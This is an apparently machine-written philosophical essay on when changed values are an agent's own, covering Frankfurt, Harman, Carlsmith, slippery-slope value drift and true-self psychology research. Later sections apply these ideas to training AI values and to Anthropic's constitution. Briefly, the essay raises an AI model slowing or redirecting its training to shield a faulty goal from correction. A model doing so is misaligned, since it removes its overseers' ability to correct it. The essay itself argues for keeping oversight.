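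Adjusting one's wants to one's circumstances is often wise. A man of forty who will never be a concert pianist does well to give up the ambition. Elster distinguished between people who deliberately shape their desires to fit what is possible and people whose desires shrink without their noticing, to spare them frustration, and only the second kind of change worried him. A man who deliberately gives up his ambition can explain what he did and why, and can still admit that it would have been wonderful to play at that level, whereas the fox who can't reach the grapes has to believe that they are sour.

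Elster also suggested a check. If a person wants to do something and knows she is free to do it or not, necessity can't be shaping her desire. So if the village girl wins a scholarship and her family supports her, and she still prefers to stay at home, her preference is probably not sour grapes. The check is useful because we don't have to reconstruct how her feelings changed between ten and twenty. But it rules out only one kind of bad history. She might still prefer to stay because the village priest has spent years convincing her that educated women are wicked.

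The effective altruist's fading anger may be partly adaptive, since being angry every day about something one person can hardly change is exhausting. To test this, someone could offer the altruist an effective way to reduce the inequality. If the anger came back, it had probably faded because it seemed useless. If the altruist showed no interest, ordinary habituation would be a better explanation, and the loss would probably be deeper.

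### Where the first values come from

Any process test that requires people to choose or reason their way to their values runs into a regress. Daniel's love of jazz is his own because he sought it out, and he sought it out because he was curious and trusted his friend's taste. We can then ask where his curiosity came from. Perhaps he cultivated it as a student because he admired a teacher, and he admired the teacher because his parents had brought him up to respect learning. Eventually we reach values he had as a small child, which other people gave him or he was born with. If a value is his own only when he acquired it through values that were already his own, then none of his values are his own.

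In *Self made*, Cushing (2017) quotes the philosopher Susan Wolf's remark that "literal self-creation is not just empirically, but logically, impossible". To choose their first values, a person would already have to exist and have values to guide the choice.

Callard states the difficulty as a dilemma adapted from Galen Strawson. Either a new value follows from the values a person already has, or it doesn't. Suppose a man who values his health comes to value exercise because it will keep him healthy. He has only worked out what his existing values require, so he hasn't given himself a new one. But if he used to hate exercise, we need to know why he gave up the hatred and not his concern for his health. If the reason is that he cared more about his health, his old values again explain the change. If there was no reason, the change was luck, and he can't take credit for it.

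Callard thinks that this leaves out aspiration. Strawson's dilemma assumes that if the earlier and later selves are connected, the earlier self must set the standard for the later one. In aspiration, she argues, the later self sets the standard. Jane measures her present efforts against the music lover she is trying to become, and finds them inadequate, rather than measuring her future love of music against what she values today. Her new value is connected to her earlier self because she worked towards it, but it is new because it didn't follow from what she valued before.

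This is a good description of Jane, but it doesn't stop the regress. Callard grants that something outside a person may start the process, as when someone happens to live in Osaka and eats remarkably well there. She also grants that many of our values go back to early childhood, when other people managed our development. An infant has no future self to look up to. The reversal also doesn't separate good influences from bad ones. After a few meetings, Elsa too may look up to the devoted cult member she hopes to become, so we still have to ask how she came to admire that person.

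Noggle (2005), in *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation*, gives an answer that applies to the infant. He thinks a change in someone's central attitudes is authentic if it grows out of her existing attitudes in a way that makes sense in light of them. A change that comes from a brain injury or "nefarious brain surgery" is not authentic. But this standard applies only when there is already a self to change, and a small child doesn't have settled central attitudes. She acquires them gradually, mostly from the people around her, and they don't displace any earlier ones. She didn't choose them, but they aren't foreign to her, because they form her first self. The regress therefore ends in childhood, at a self that nobody could have been required to create.

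This seems the right place to stop, but it has an uncomfortable consequence for the man whose teachers raised him from infancy to revere the Leader. If the reverence was among his first settled attitudes, it didn't override anything, so it looks as much his own as another child's love of her grandmother. Noggle's answer also makes the verdict depend heavily on age, since the same lessons would count as brainwashing if the teachers gave them to a thirty-year-old who despised the Leader.

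We could accept this and say that the teachers wronged the boy in some other way, but it is better to look at what they did to his ability to think for himself. Every upbringing gives children values they didn't choose. A good one also teaches them to notice when those values conflict, to listen to people who disagree, and to change their minds. The Leader's teachers presumably punished all of that. The boy's reverence may have begun innocently enough, but it has lasted because they kept him from learning how to question it.

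Philosophers draw a similar distinction in a dispute about free will. According to Sripada, in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, they mostly agree that victims of brainwashing seem unfree but disagree about why. Some say the victims lack ultimate control over what they do, while others say manipulation damages their psychological capacities. Only the second explanation leaves a process test useful. If a value is suspect because its holder lacked ultimate control over where it came from, then everyone's first values are equally suspect, and the test can't distinguish between anybody. If it is suspect because someone damaged or bypassed the holder's capacities, we can still separate the Leader's pupil and Beth from people with an ordinary upbringing.

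### Values that come from training

Noggle's answer is about people, but it could also be applied to an AI system whose maker trained values into it. When training starts, the weights are random numbers and the system has no values. If training then produces steady preferences that guide what the system does, those preferences haven't replaced any others. On Noggle's account, they would be the system's own in the way that a child's first values are hers. The company's role in producing them would not by itself show that they were imposed, any more than parents' role in shaping a child's first values does.

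The hospital's model, by contrast, already preferred to give patients bad news plainly when its maker retrained it to reassure them. If that preference was steady enough to be a value, the retraining resembles what the dean did to Beth. The maker adjusted the weights until the model's letters became comforting, without giving it reasons to think that such letters are better for patients. The result would have been much the same whether or not the model had found the new policy convincing, whereas someone who reads a one-sided pamphlet can still reject it.

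Developers train models in stages, so it is often unclear which of these descriptions fits. A model that has only learned to predict text may write as easily as a monarchist or as a communist, depending on how the text begins. Such a model may have no settled political values for later training to override, and that training would be more like an upbringing. But if the model already favoured one side across many different tasks, the same training would be more like brainwashing. Researchers could investigate this by testing copies saved at different points in training, as Bhatia and colleagues did, though they would need to check how consistently the model favoured a side as well as which side it favoured.

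The example of the Leader's pupil suggests another test. Training might leave a model able to notice that its values conflict, to say so, and to respond to arguments about them. Or it might teach the model to repeat approved opinions and change the subject when anyone questions them. By the standard that separates a good upbringing from the Leader's school, the model has a better claim to its values in the first case, even if the company chose all the values in both cases.

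Ammann's test is much harder to satisfy. A model under training can't usually slow, stop or redirect the process, and there is good reason not to let it, since it could then protect a faulty goal from correction. Parents face a milder version of this problem when they correct a child who would rather be left alone. So a developer may be right to retrain a model in a way that makes its new values less its own. Anthropic hopes its Claude models will come to endorse the values it gives them, but Beth endorses hers too, which leaves open how much an agent's endorsement can add.

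## Judging by the agent's endorsement

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that a desire is a person's own if he endorses it and wants it to move him. His 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* uses examples like that of two men who have the same addiction and crave the drug equally. The unwilling addict hates his craving and fights it, but usually loses. The willing addict is glad of his and would try to bring it back if it began to fade. On Frankfurt's theory, the willing addict's craving is his own. The unwilling addict has the craving too, but when it moves him to take the drug, he is more like someone pushed by a stronger man.

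Frankfurt calls an ordinary desire, such as the desire for the drug, a first-order desire, and a desire about one's desires a second-order desire. Wanting to have a desire is not enough to make it one's own. In another of his examples, a doctor who treats addicts wants to feel their craving so he can understand them better, but he doesn't want it to make him take the drug. Frankfurt calls someone who has desires but doesn't care which of them moves him a wanton. An addict of this kind acts on whichever desire is strongest, without siding with any of them.

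By this standard, the Parfit landowner's love of his estate is his own if he is content to let it guide him. If he feels uneasy whenever it leads him to raise a tenant's rent, and wishes he were still a man who would forgive the rent, that love isn't fully his, even though he acts on it.

It is less clear why the second-order desire should take priority. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines Harriet, who has a sadistic wish to see a colleague fail and wishes she didn't. Both are desires, so he asks why the second should take priority over the first. If Harriet must also endorse the second, she needs a third-order desire, and so on without end. Sometimes the first-order desire even seems to be the better guide to who someone is. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps a runaway slave while believing he ought to turn him in, and he thinks himself wicked for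 it. Most readers think Huck's sympathy reflects who he is better than his disapproval of it does.

Frankfurt later argued that the chain can stop where a person is wholehearted, which means roughly that she is satisfied with a desire and has no wish to change it. Harriet and Huck are divided, so neither is wholehearted. But wholeheartedness only describes how a person's attitudes fit together at one time. The young socialist and the old landowner may both be wholehearted about opposing values, so we still have to decide whose approval to ask for.

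### Asking the earlier self

At twenty, the Russian would not have approved of the landowner he became. If a new value were an agent's own only when the earlier self approved of it, the values he picked up through comfort and pleasant dinners with the neighbours would not be his own. Nor would the loyalty of the man whose employer flattered him into it, since he had no wish to become more loyal. Requiring the earlier self's approval therefore protects an agent well against corruption.

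This test also rules out much of what people learn about what matters. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) considers someone who might join the Army Reserves in peacetime. She doesn't mind what other people call her laziness, and she likes her tendency to challenge authority. Service would make her tougher, more self-assured and more respectful of authority, and she would come to value these traits. She doesn't value them yet, so by this test they could never be her own. The new values of the man who used to take part in racist attacks would fail even more clearly, because his work with refugees would have disgusted his earlier self.

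The earlier self could instead approve of certain ways of changing and leave the result open. The young Russian might accept losing his socialism through reading and argument, but not through getting used to good wine. This is much more sensible, but it requires him to know which influences count as learning. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who discovers that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, regularly turns readers into egoists and would do the same to him. He may regard this as a kind of brainwashing, but if he reads the novel, he will think it showed him a more compelling way to live. If he approves in advance of whatever honest books do to him, he has agreed to become an egoist, but approving only of books that leave his altruism alone would rule out learning anything about whether to be an altruist.

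### Asking the later self

The later self knows what it is like to hold the new value, but its approval is weak evidence that the value is its own, because successful indoctrination produces the approval along with the value, as it did with Beth. Disapproval is more informative, because it shows that the agent acquired the new value without coming to endorse it. The effective altruist disliked no longer feeling angry at inequality, so by Frankfurt's standard the new indifference was not yet the altruist's own.

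People nevertheless rely on later approval all the time, often with good reason. Harman once had to choose between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should work. She suggests that a general principle might seem to support such reasoning. The principle is that you should prefer something now if you reasonably expect that you will later reasonably prefer it, and that you won't then be worse placed to know the facts or judge them.

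A similar principle for beliefs has some appeal. If you knew that tomorrow, with better evidence, you would reasonably be 90 percent sure a bridge was unsafe, it would be odd to feel confident about crossing it today. Your later self would be like an expert on the same question, since the truth about the bridge doesn't depend on when you ask.

Harman argues that preferences are different, because what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom we love, and that changes. Her main example is much like the case of Deborah and the virus. If a fourteen-year-old has a child now, she will love him and be glad that she didn't wait. Her gladness won't be unreasonable, even if she can see that her life would have gone much better had she waited and had a different child later. But she doesn't love him yet, because he doesn't exist, so her future love can't justify that preference now, and she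 should wait.

Harman's other main example is more controversial. The parents of a deaf baby can choose a cochlear implant that would let him hear well enough to take part fully in hearing life. If they refuse it, he will probably grow up happy, with friendships and a character shaped by his deafness, and both he and they will be glad they did. Harman thinks their gladness would be reasonable but that they should still choose the implant, because being deaf closes off more than it opens up. Many deaf people reject that comparison, but her argument against the principle depends only on the weaker claim that the parents' future gladness doesn't oblige them to prefer deafness now.

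A simpler explanation of what has gone wrong seems to be that the fourteen-year-old will be glad whichever choice she makes, since if she waits she will love the child she has later. Her gladness therefore can't show which choice to make. Harman accepts this but thinks it leaves something out, because people who expect to be glad either way often conclude that they can't go wrong, and the girl can. Comparing how glad she would be after each choice doesn't help either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and barely manages. A fifth would make all of them considerably worse off, yet Mary would love the child so much that she couldn't bear the thought of life without him. If she prudently decided not to have a fifth child, she would be far less intensely glad of her decision, even though it was right.

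An agent's later gladness about a choice is good evidence for that choice when the agent is glad because the choice was good. Harman, for example, will be glad she worked on her paper because working was in fact the better choice. She lists several things that undermine the evidence: the gladness may be unreasonable, rest on misleading information, or come from attachment to someone. It may also come from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become, a problem that most deep changes of value raise. The landowner can hardly picture himself as a contented man who gave away his land, so his relief at having kept it is poor evidence that he was right to change.

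But his love of the estate is still his own, just as the young mother's love is plainly hers even though it can't justify her decision to conceive. Harman's argument is about whether later approval shows that a choice was right, and an agent can own a value that it was wrong to acquire. The argument bears on ownership because it removes one reason for trusting the later self. A later self doesn't gain authority over the earlier one by being reasonable, well informed and glad.

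Harman leaves open whether someone can also reasonably regret a choice that was best in every way she should care about. If so, later disapproval is less reliable too.

### Asking a better-informed self

We could instead ask what the agent would approve of if it knew more and thought more clearly. The young Russian would then be open to correction, because his better-informed self might have learned he was wrong about the land. As in Christman's test, Beth could object once she knew what the dean had done.

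Carlsmith examines a related view in the philosophy of value, on which something is valuable for a person if an idealised version of that person would value it. The view handles many everyday mistakes well. In one of his examples, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but he would stop worrying about it if he knew it was an unconscious robot. In another, Betty is passionate about a cause only because she wants to impress a friend, and she would give up the cause if she understood her motives.

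In harder cases, the answer depends on how we idealise the agent. If an agent's goal were written down in one place, as in a simple machine built to make paperclips, we could give the agent more information without changing the goal. People's goals aren't stored that way, and their desires, principles and habits of thought conflict. Idealising a person therefore requires settling those conflicts, and there are many methods for doing so. Carlsmith considers three ways to choose among these methods.

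One approach is to look for a procedure that is right for everybody, and the best candidate is to give the person all the facts. But knowing everything about two things you love doesn't determine which to give up. The order in which someone learns the facts may also affect the values he ends up with, as a chance meeting can in ordinary life. And a mind that could hold all the facts would be very unlike ours. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines for a purpose he can't explain to the original Carlsmith, who would rather have a world of happy puppies. It is hard to say whether the larger mind has discovered something valuable or only has values that are foreign to the original.

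Another way is to use whatever method of reflection the person now favours. This respects the person, but people are often unsure how to reflect and can be wrong about it. Someone might trust a method that would lock in his present prejudices before he had learned anything.

The remaining option is to use the method that the person would favour after idealisation. This is circular, and almost any method can pass. If a process turned a man into a paperclip fanatic, he might well believe afterwards that it had shown him the truth. Relying on the later self's approval has the same problem.

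Carlsmith allows that different methods of idealising a person might give the same answer, or that partial agreement might be enough. None of the idealised selves he finds at all plausible would want to torture cats, so he can safely conclude that doing so would be a mistake for him. But the methods are likely to give different answers in the cases where we most need a verdict. For example, we could idealise Beth by telling her everything and letting her think with the values she has now, or by first undoing the brainwashing and then telling her everything. These two versions of her might well disagree. To choose between them, we would have to decide whether the new values are hers, which is what we wanted to find out.

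Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are advisers, and that a person has to choose how far to listen to them. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith replied that the friend was free to reject such a self. This is good advice for someone deciding what to become, but less useful to the Russian's wife, because she has to judge a man who has already chosen, and any later self can say that it chose its values.

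### Approval one step at a time

One reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested idealising in small steps, with the self at each step approving the next. An agent would then only have to trust a slightly wiser self, rather than a distant one it couldn't understand. Sensible people usually proceed this way, but an agent could approve of each step without approving of where the steps eventually lead.

The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates this with a story about Gandhi. Someone offers Gandhi a fortune to take a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die and knows that he would kill after taking the pill. Then someone offers him a large payment for a pill that removes only one hundredth of his reluctance to kill. He could do a lot of good with the money and would still be almost entirely himself, so he accepts. The next pill comes with the same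 payment, but he is now slightly less reluctant to kill when he decides whether to take it. He accepts again, and keeps accepting until he has no reluctance left.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose Gandhi can take up to 100 pills and receives 1 unit of payment for each. The expected harm after n pills is n²/60 units, so each pill adds more harm than the one before. After n pills, he gives any further harm a weight of 1 − n/100, so he counts it in full at first, counts half of it after 50 pills, and ignores it after 100. He considers only the next pill, which adds (2n + 1)/60 units of harm, and takes it if the payment is greater than that harm multiplied by his current weight.

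| Pills taken so far | Harm the next pill would add | Weight he now gives to harm | Harm of the next pill as he now counts it | Total so far by the first Gandhi's values |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 8.3 |
| 30 | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 15.0 |
| 50 | 1.68 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 8.3 |
| 70 | 2.35 | 0.30 | 0.71 | −11.7 |
| 99 | 3.32 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −64.4 |

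He never counts the harm of the next pill as more than 0.84, so he always accepts the payment of 1. The first Gandhi counts harm in full, so by his values the net benefit of taking n pills is n − n²/60. This is highest after 30 pills, when the payments total 30 and the harm totals 15. It falls to zero after 60 pills and to about −67 after all 100. He approved of each pill when he took it, yet the first Gandhi would think the result a disaster.

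Much of the trouble comes from looking only one pill ahead. Suppose every self correctly predicts what all the later ones will do. The Gandhi who has taken 63 pills would then refuse another, because he knows that his later selves would go on to 100, bringing him 37 units of payment but 37.2 units of harm by his own values. The Gandhi at 43 would also refuse, since one more pill would lead to 63, for 20 units of payment and 20.1 of harm. All the earlier selves would willingly go to 43, so he would stop there, with a total of about 12 by the first Gandhi's values. That is not much worse than 15, but it requires extremely precise predictions, and people generally expect their values to change less than they do.

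Alexander's remedy is to set a limit in advance and make it hard to pass. Gandhi might give a friend all but 30 of the pills, with instructions never to hand over the rest. He needs a binding arrangement because after 30 pills he will want another and will have a good argument for it. Even by the first Gandhi's values, the 31st pill does only 0.02 units more harm than good. The same is nearly true of the 32nd, so no single pill looks like the obvious place to stop. Alexander therefore recommends a limit that stands out, so that crossing it is unmistakable. He calls it a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied the points people settle on because they are conspicuous. The lawyer who drifted from defending tenants to siding with landlords could have set one by telling her partner at the start that she would take no more than one landlord's case a year.

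Like requiring the earlier self's approval, a fixed limit can stop an agent from learning. Gandhi could avoid some of this by telling his friend beforehand to move the limit if the facts turned out to be different. For example, if he discovered that the pills did only half the harm he had expected, the best stopping point by his original values would be 60. But if he came to think that he had always cared too much about harm, his friend couldn't tell whether he had become wiser or the pills had changed his mind.

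### Endorsement in the design of AI systems

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose constraints for AI systems that affect what their users want. They think such influence is unavoidable, since a website's recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan in a weekend, so designers should govern it. One of their constraints requires "reflective endorsement". It considers everything that happens to a person over some period, together with the preferences the person has at the end of it. It then measures how dissatisfied someone with those final preferences would be with the whole course of events, and requires

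D(τ; θ_T) < ε,

where D is the dissatisfaction, τ the course of events, θ_T the preferences at the final time T, and ε the most dissatisfaction that the designers will tolerate. D is high if the person would prefer a different course that was readily available.

Kanwal and Tran judge from the end of the period because people often come to regret things they enjoyed at the time and appreciate things they disliked. A piano student may hate scales at ten and be grateful for them at twenty. But because the constraint relies on the later self's judgment, a system that thoroughly reshaped its users' preferences would satisfy it more easily than one that left them with doubts. The verdict also depends on the choice of T, as Kanwal and Tran acknowledge. Finley, who became obsessed with jazz after weeks of recommended videos, might endorse those weeks at the end of the month and regret them a year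 later. Kanwal and Tran mention that they could instead require endorsement over a longer stretch, but say they chose a single time for simplicity.

Besides endorsement, Kanwal and Tran use a constraint that limits how far a system may move a person's preferences from where they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. It restricts both the sum of these distances over the whole period and the distance at any one moment. They describe the second restriction as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula measures how far the person's preferences are from the baseline, not how fast they are changing. A limit on distance is more useful against gradual drift than a limit on speed. If the baseline is a Gandhi who takes no pills, and the distance is the number of pills he has taken, a maximum distance of 30 would stop him at 30 pills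 however slowly he took them, while a speed limit of one pill a day would let him finish all 100 in a little over three months.

Under a further constraint, a system should not make people's beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape their preferences. That would rule out much ordinary manipulation, but not the novel that turns altruists into egoists without telling them anything false. Kanwal and Tran also point out that how a person would be if the system left them alone is a poor baseline when their present path includes addiction or violence. They offer the scheme as a sketch and leave designers to decide how to measure preferences and how much change to allow.

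An AI system's endorsement of its own values raises the same problem. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic hopes Claude will endorse these values as an expression of who it is, much as Frankfurt's theory would require. But it acknowledges that training on the document shapes Claude's endorsement of it, so it does not treat that endorsement as strong evidence that Anthropic has got things right. Anthropic compares its position to that of parents, but notes that it has much greater influence and a commercial motive.

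Anthropic doesn't make safety depend on Claude's agreement either. It explains why it wants Claude not to undermine human oversight and correction, and it hopes Claude will accept the reasons. But it wants Claude to value this kind of safety for its own sake even if Claude rejects those reasons, because training might have given Claude worse values than Anthropic intended. Anthropic accepts that it may therefore impose restrictions it would regret if it could check Claude's values better. It is reasonable for Anthropic to welcome Claude's agreement without letting anything important depend on it, because Anthropic produced that agreement itself.

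An independent summary, also called *Claude's Constitution*, describes an experiment from one of Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. Anthropic gave four models the full text of the constitution and asked each one 25 times whether it endorsed the document. It also asked what they would change and which provision was weakest. Claude Mythos Preview said yes in its opening sentence every time. Claude Opus 4.6 also endorsed the document consistently, but only after working through tensions in it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed it in 48 percent of its answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 16 percent. In one answer, a model said the values felt "like mine rather than like a costume I'm wearing".

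Frankfurt's willing addict could say the same of his craving, and Beth could say it of her devotion to philosophy. The differences between the models don't show which model's values are most fully its own. A model may say yes quickly because it was trained more thoroughly, or hesitate because it has thought harder about the question. The models' criticisms are probably more useful than their approval, especially criticisms that Anthropic didn't expect or train them to make.

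Developers can also question a model's earlier self after the change, which nobody can do with Beth. They could give the document to a copy saved before any training on it. If that copy already had steady values and endorsed the document for reasons it could defend, the later model's approval would no longer look like a mere product of that training. If the copy objected, the developers would have an earlier and a later self, each approving of its own values.

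## Judging by the direction of the change

When an earlier and a later self each approve of their own values, many people would decide between them by asking whose values are better. If a man leaves a racist gang and starts working with refugees, his friends may say that he has finally found himself. If a man who worked with refugees joins the gang, his friends are more likely to say that he has lost his way, or that the gang got hold of him. They treat the improvement as his own and the deterioration as something that happened to him, though loneliness and chance meetings may have influenced both changes in the same way.

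People who talk this way assume that everyone has a *true self*, a core that is there all along whether or not it shows. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) say people use this concept when they speak of being true to yourself or revealing who you really are. They argue that people's moral judgements shape how they understand the true self, and most people imagine that it is good. This suggests a test of ownership. A new value is the agent's own if it brings the agent closer to its true self, and foreign if it leads the agent away from its true self. Parfit's young Russian was thinking this way when he described the man he feared he would become as a corrupted self.

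### Which losses seem to change a person most

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, ran five experiments on which parts of the mind people consider essential to who someone is. In one, an accountant called Jim has a partial brain transplant after a car crash. Each participant read that Jim either thought and acted as before or had lost one of four things: his ability to recognise objects, his desires, his memories or his moral conscience. Participants rated how strongly they disagreed that the patient was still Jim.

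Other participants imagined a pill that removes a single trait, a soul that moves into a new body, or an old friend they had not seen for 40 years. The table gives the average ratings. For the soul, a higher number means the trait is more likely to move with it. In the other rows, a higher number means a greater change to the person.

| Story | Participants | Scale | Moral traits | Personality | Memories | Desires | Perception |
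|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Brain transplant | 148 | 1 to 7 | 4.8 | – | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Pill | 209 | 0 to 100 | 60.7 | 51.8 | 39.2 | 40.4 | 37.7 |
| Soul in a new body | 318 | 1 to 7 | 4.7 | – | 4.2 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Old friend | 79 | 0 to 100 | 62.3 | 45.3 | 36.1 | 31.1 | 29.7 |

In the remaining experiment, 118 people read that someone had been reincarnated with his true self intact, and chose which of two traits was more likely to have survived. They chose every moral trait more often than any other character trait. They chose honesty in 89 percent of its pairings, creativity in 47 percent and messiness in 6 percent.

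We can compare the size of these effects by dividing the average gap between moral traits and memories by how much that gap varied between participants. The test statistics imply values of about 1.1 for the pill and 1.0 for the old friend, which are large effects, and 0.45 for the soul, which is moderate. Some memories still mattered a great deal. In the pill study, losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69, compared with 19 for celebrities. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that people care about memories mainly for the relationships they support, and about moral traits because they show who can be trusted as a friend or partner.

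These experiments show that moral change matters, but they give little support to the idea that only change for the worse makes people less themselves. A pill that cured psychopathy scored 74, and one that removed empathy scored 64. When an old friend had new moral traits, the seven unattractive ones, such as racism and cruelty, averaged 65, and the seven attractive ones, such as honesty and generosity, averaged 60. *Investigating the Moral Self* similarly reports that moral changes in both directions disrupt a person's identity, as others see it, more than memory loss does. It also reports that people who score higher on a measure of psychopathy give moral traits less extra weight, and sometimes none.

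In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) studied real illnesses rather than imaginary pills. They recruited 248 volunteers with a sick relative through online support groups, and three-quarters of them described a husband, wife or partner. The patients had one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages empathy and social restraint, Alzheimer's disease mainly affects memory, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly affects movement.

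| Disease | Patients | "Still the same person underneath", from 1 to 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| ALS | 58 | 4.2 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 114 | 3.4 |
| Frontotemporal dementia | 76 | 3.0 |

Strohminger and Nichols combined this question with three similar ones and found differences of 1.54 standard deviations between frontotemporal dementia and ALS, 1.05 between Alzheimer's and ALS, and 0.45 between the two dementias. Severity doesn't explain these differences, because the three diseases interfered with daily life about equally.

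They then estimated each symptom's contribution with the others held constant. A rise of one standard deviation in moral change went with a rise of 0.73 in perceived change of identity. The figure was 0.15 for language problems and close to zero for memory loss. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, it was a little over 0.5 for moral change and 0.28 for memory loss. The memory figure was not statistically significant, but with 114 patients the study can't rule out that memory matters too.

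Each relative rated both the patient's morals and identity on one occasion. A wife whose husband has become cold to her may rate him lower on everything. Dementia also seldom makes people kinder, so these ratings provide little evidence of how the families would have judged an equal improvement.

### Improvement and deterioration compared

In 1848, Phineas Gage was directing a crew blasting rock for a railroad in Vermont when an explosion drove an iron rod through his head. He survived, and according to Shoemaker and Tobia's *Personal Identity*, he was sitting in a chair talking when the doctor arrived half an hour later. But his character had changed for the worse, and his friends said he was "no longer Gage". Philosophers often cite the story to show that a large enough change can make someone a different person.

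Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, suspected that the direction of the change mattered more than its size. He gave 140 people one of two versions of a story about a man named Phineas. In one, Phineas is extremely kind and enjoys helping people, then becomes extremely cruel and enjoys harming them. In the other, he starts out cruel and becomes kind. Participants then rated whether they agreed with Art, who thinks Phineas has changed but is still the same person, or with Bart, who thinks Phineas no longer exists and someone else has taken his place. On a scale from 1 (fully agree with Art) to 7 (fully agree with Bart), the average was 3.26 when Phineas got worse and 2.61 when he got better, a fairly small difference of 0.36 standard deviations.

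Tobia did the same with Parfit's Russian. Half of another 140 participants read the original story, and half read about a young man who opposes socialism, tries to stop himself from ever giving the land away, and later wants to give it to the peasants. The averages were 3.63 for the original and 2.85 for the reversed version. Tobia reports an effect size of 0.40, but the standard deviations he gives would make it about 0.33.

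The answers he offered also allow another explanation of the result. Art said that the wife was free to release the land from the young man's arrangement, and Bart said that she was still bound. The peasants get the land if Bart is right in the original story, and if Art is right in the reversed one. So participants who wanted the peasants to have the land would have produced the same result even if they had no view about who the older man was. The Gage experiment doesn't have this problem and is better evidence.

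The novel *Flowers for Algernon* offers a similar example. Surgery makes a mentally disabled man, Charlie, exceptionally intelligent, and then his intelligence fades. Tobia notes that readers have seen the improvement as revealing Charlie's real identity and the decline as a kind of death. But the decline returns him roughly to where he started, so the two changes are about the same size, and size can't explain the different reactions. As Tobia acknowledges, the first change isn't purely an improvement, because the intelligent Charlie is also more selfish.

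### Whose idea of improvement

If people attribute to the true self whatever changes they see as improvements, those with different values should attribute different changes to it. Newman, Bloom and Knobe tested this in 2014. The best evidence now comes from *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025), which repeated two of their experiments with a larger sample of 803 Americans.

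In the first study, participants read about twelve people who had changed. Four had become morally better, four had become worse, and four had changed in a neutral way, such as coming to prefer cats to dogs. Participants said whether each change was caused by the person's true self, the "surface self" that people learn from society, or neither. On average, they chose the true self for 2.7 of the four improvements, 2.1 of the four deteriorations and 1.5 of the four neutral changes. The gap between improvements and deteriorations was 0.62 standard deviations, close to the 0.53 that Newman, Bloom and Knobe had found with 130 people.

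The tendency is real, but it has many exceptions. Participants also attributed more than half of the changes for the worse to the true self. In a story about a romantic partner, the direction of the change made no reliable difference. In a story about a boss, 59 percent attributed a change for the worse to the true self, while 44 percent did so for a change for the better.

In the second experiment, participants read about four people who had moved in a conservative direction, for example from atheism to religion or from promiscuity to monogamy, and four who had moved in a liberal direction, for example from sexism to belief in equality. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how far something deep within the person had always been calling for the change.

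| Participants | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
|---|---:|---:|
| 414 liberals | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.6 | 6.6 |

Each group saw the true self more in changes towards its own values. Politics and the type of change together accounted for about 35 percent of the relevant variation in the ratings, compared with 4 percent among the 201 people in the original study. Americans may have become more divided between 2014 and 2022, when Lee and Feldman collected their data, or the original estimate may have been too low. The two groups disagreed much more about the conservative changes than the liberal ones, probably because one of the "liberal" changes was from greed to generosity, which few conservatives would object to.

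Lee and Feldman also asked how well each change fitted social norms. Changes that fitted the norms better seemed somewhat truer to the person, but the correlations were weak, at most 0.3, so participants weren't simply equating the true self with what society expects.

FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in an atlas of replications, also lists as successful Feldman and Wong's 2025 replication of Strohminger and Nichols's 2014 work on the importance of moral traits. Lee and Feldman mention earlier studies in which Lefebvre and Krettenauer found belief in a moral true self across age groups, and De Freitas and colleagues found it consistently across cultures and among people with a low opinion of humanity. The belief therefore seems unlikely to be only American. The evidence that political views shift the verdict is narrower, since Lee and Feldman recruited only Americans.

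### A different person, or only a different character

The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom object to reading such results as judgements of identity. They think participants who say that someone is no longer the same person mean that he has become very unlike his former self (a change in qualitative identity), not that somebody else has taken his place (a change in numerical identity). Bloom's view deserves some weight because he also worked on the original true-self experiments.

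Several of the results support them. A scale from 0 to 100 encourages people to report degrees of difference. The volunteers in the dementia study called the patients their husbands and wives, which they would not do if they literally believed that a different person had replaced their spouse. Even in Tobia's experiments, where Bart says that the original man has ceased to exist, the average answer was on Art's side of the midpoint in all four versions.

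Tobia's use of Art and Bart is nevertheless the most direct reply to the objection, because it spells out what a different person would mean and the direction of the change still affected the answers. He adds that assuming these participants misunderstood numerical identity takes for granted the theory that their answers are supposed to test. But he also allows that they may have been exaggerating, as people do when they say "I am not myself today". The answers shifted towards Bart by about two-thirds of a point, as we would expect if a few participants used his answer to express dismay.

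The soul and reincarnation stories are another possible reply, because in them the person has survived and the only question is what came with him. But someone could answer "his honesty" because it was what people most admired about him, without thinking that he would stop existing if he told lies.

Another reply accepts that "same person" has two meanings but holds that neither is careless speech. In *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, Knobe starts from Tobia's story and relates such judgements to concepts with two sets of criteria. For example, a woman who runs experiments all day but doesn't care whether her results are true is a scientist by profession, yet we may say that she isn't really a scientist. Similarly, the injured Gage could be the same person by the criteria that determine who owns his house, but not by those that concern what he stood for.

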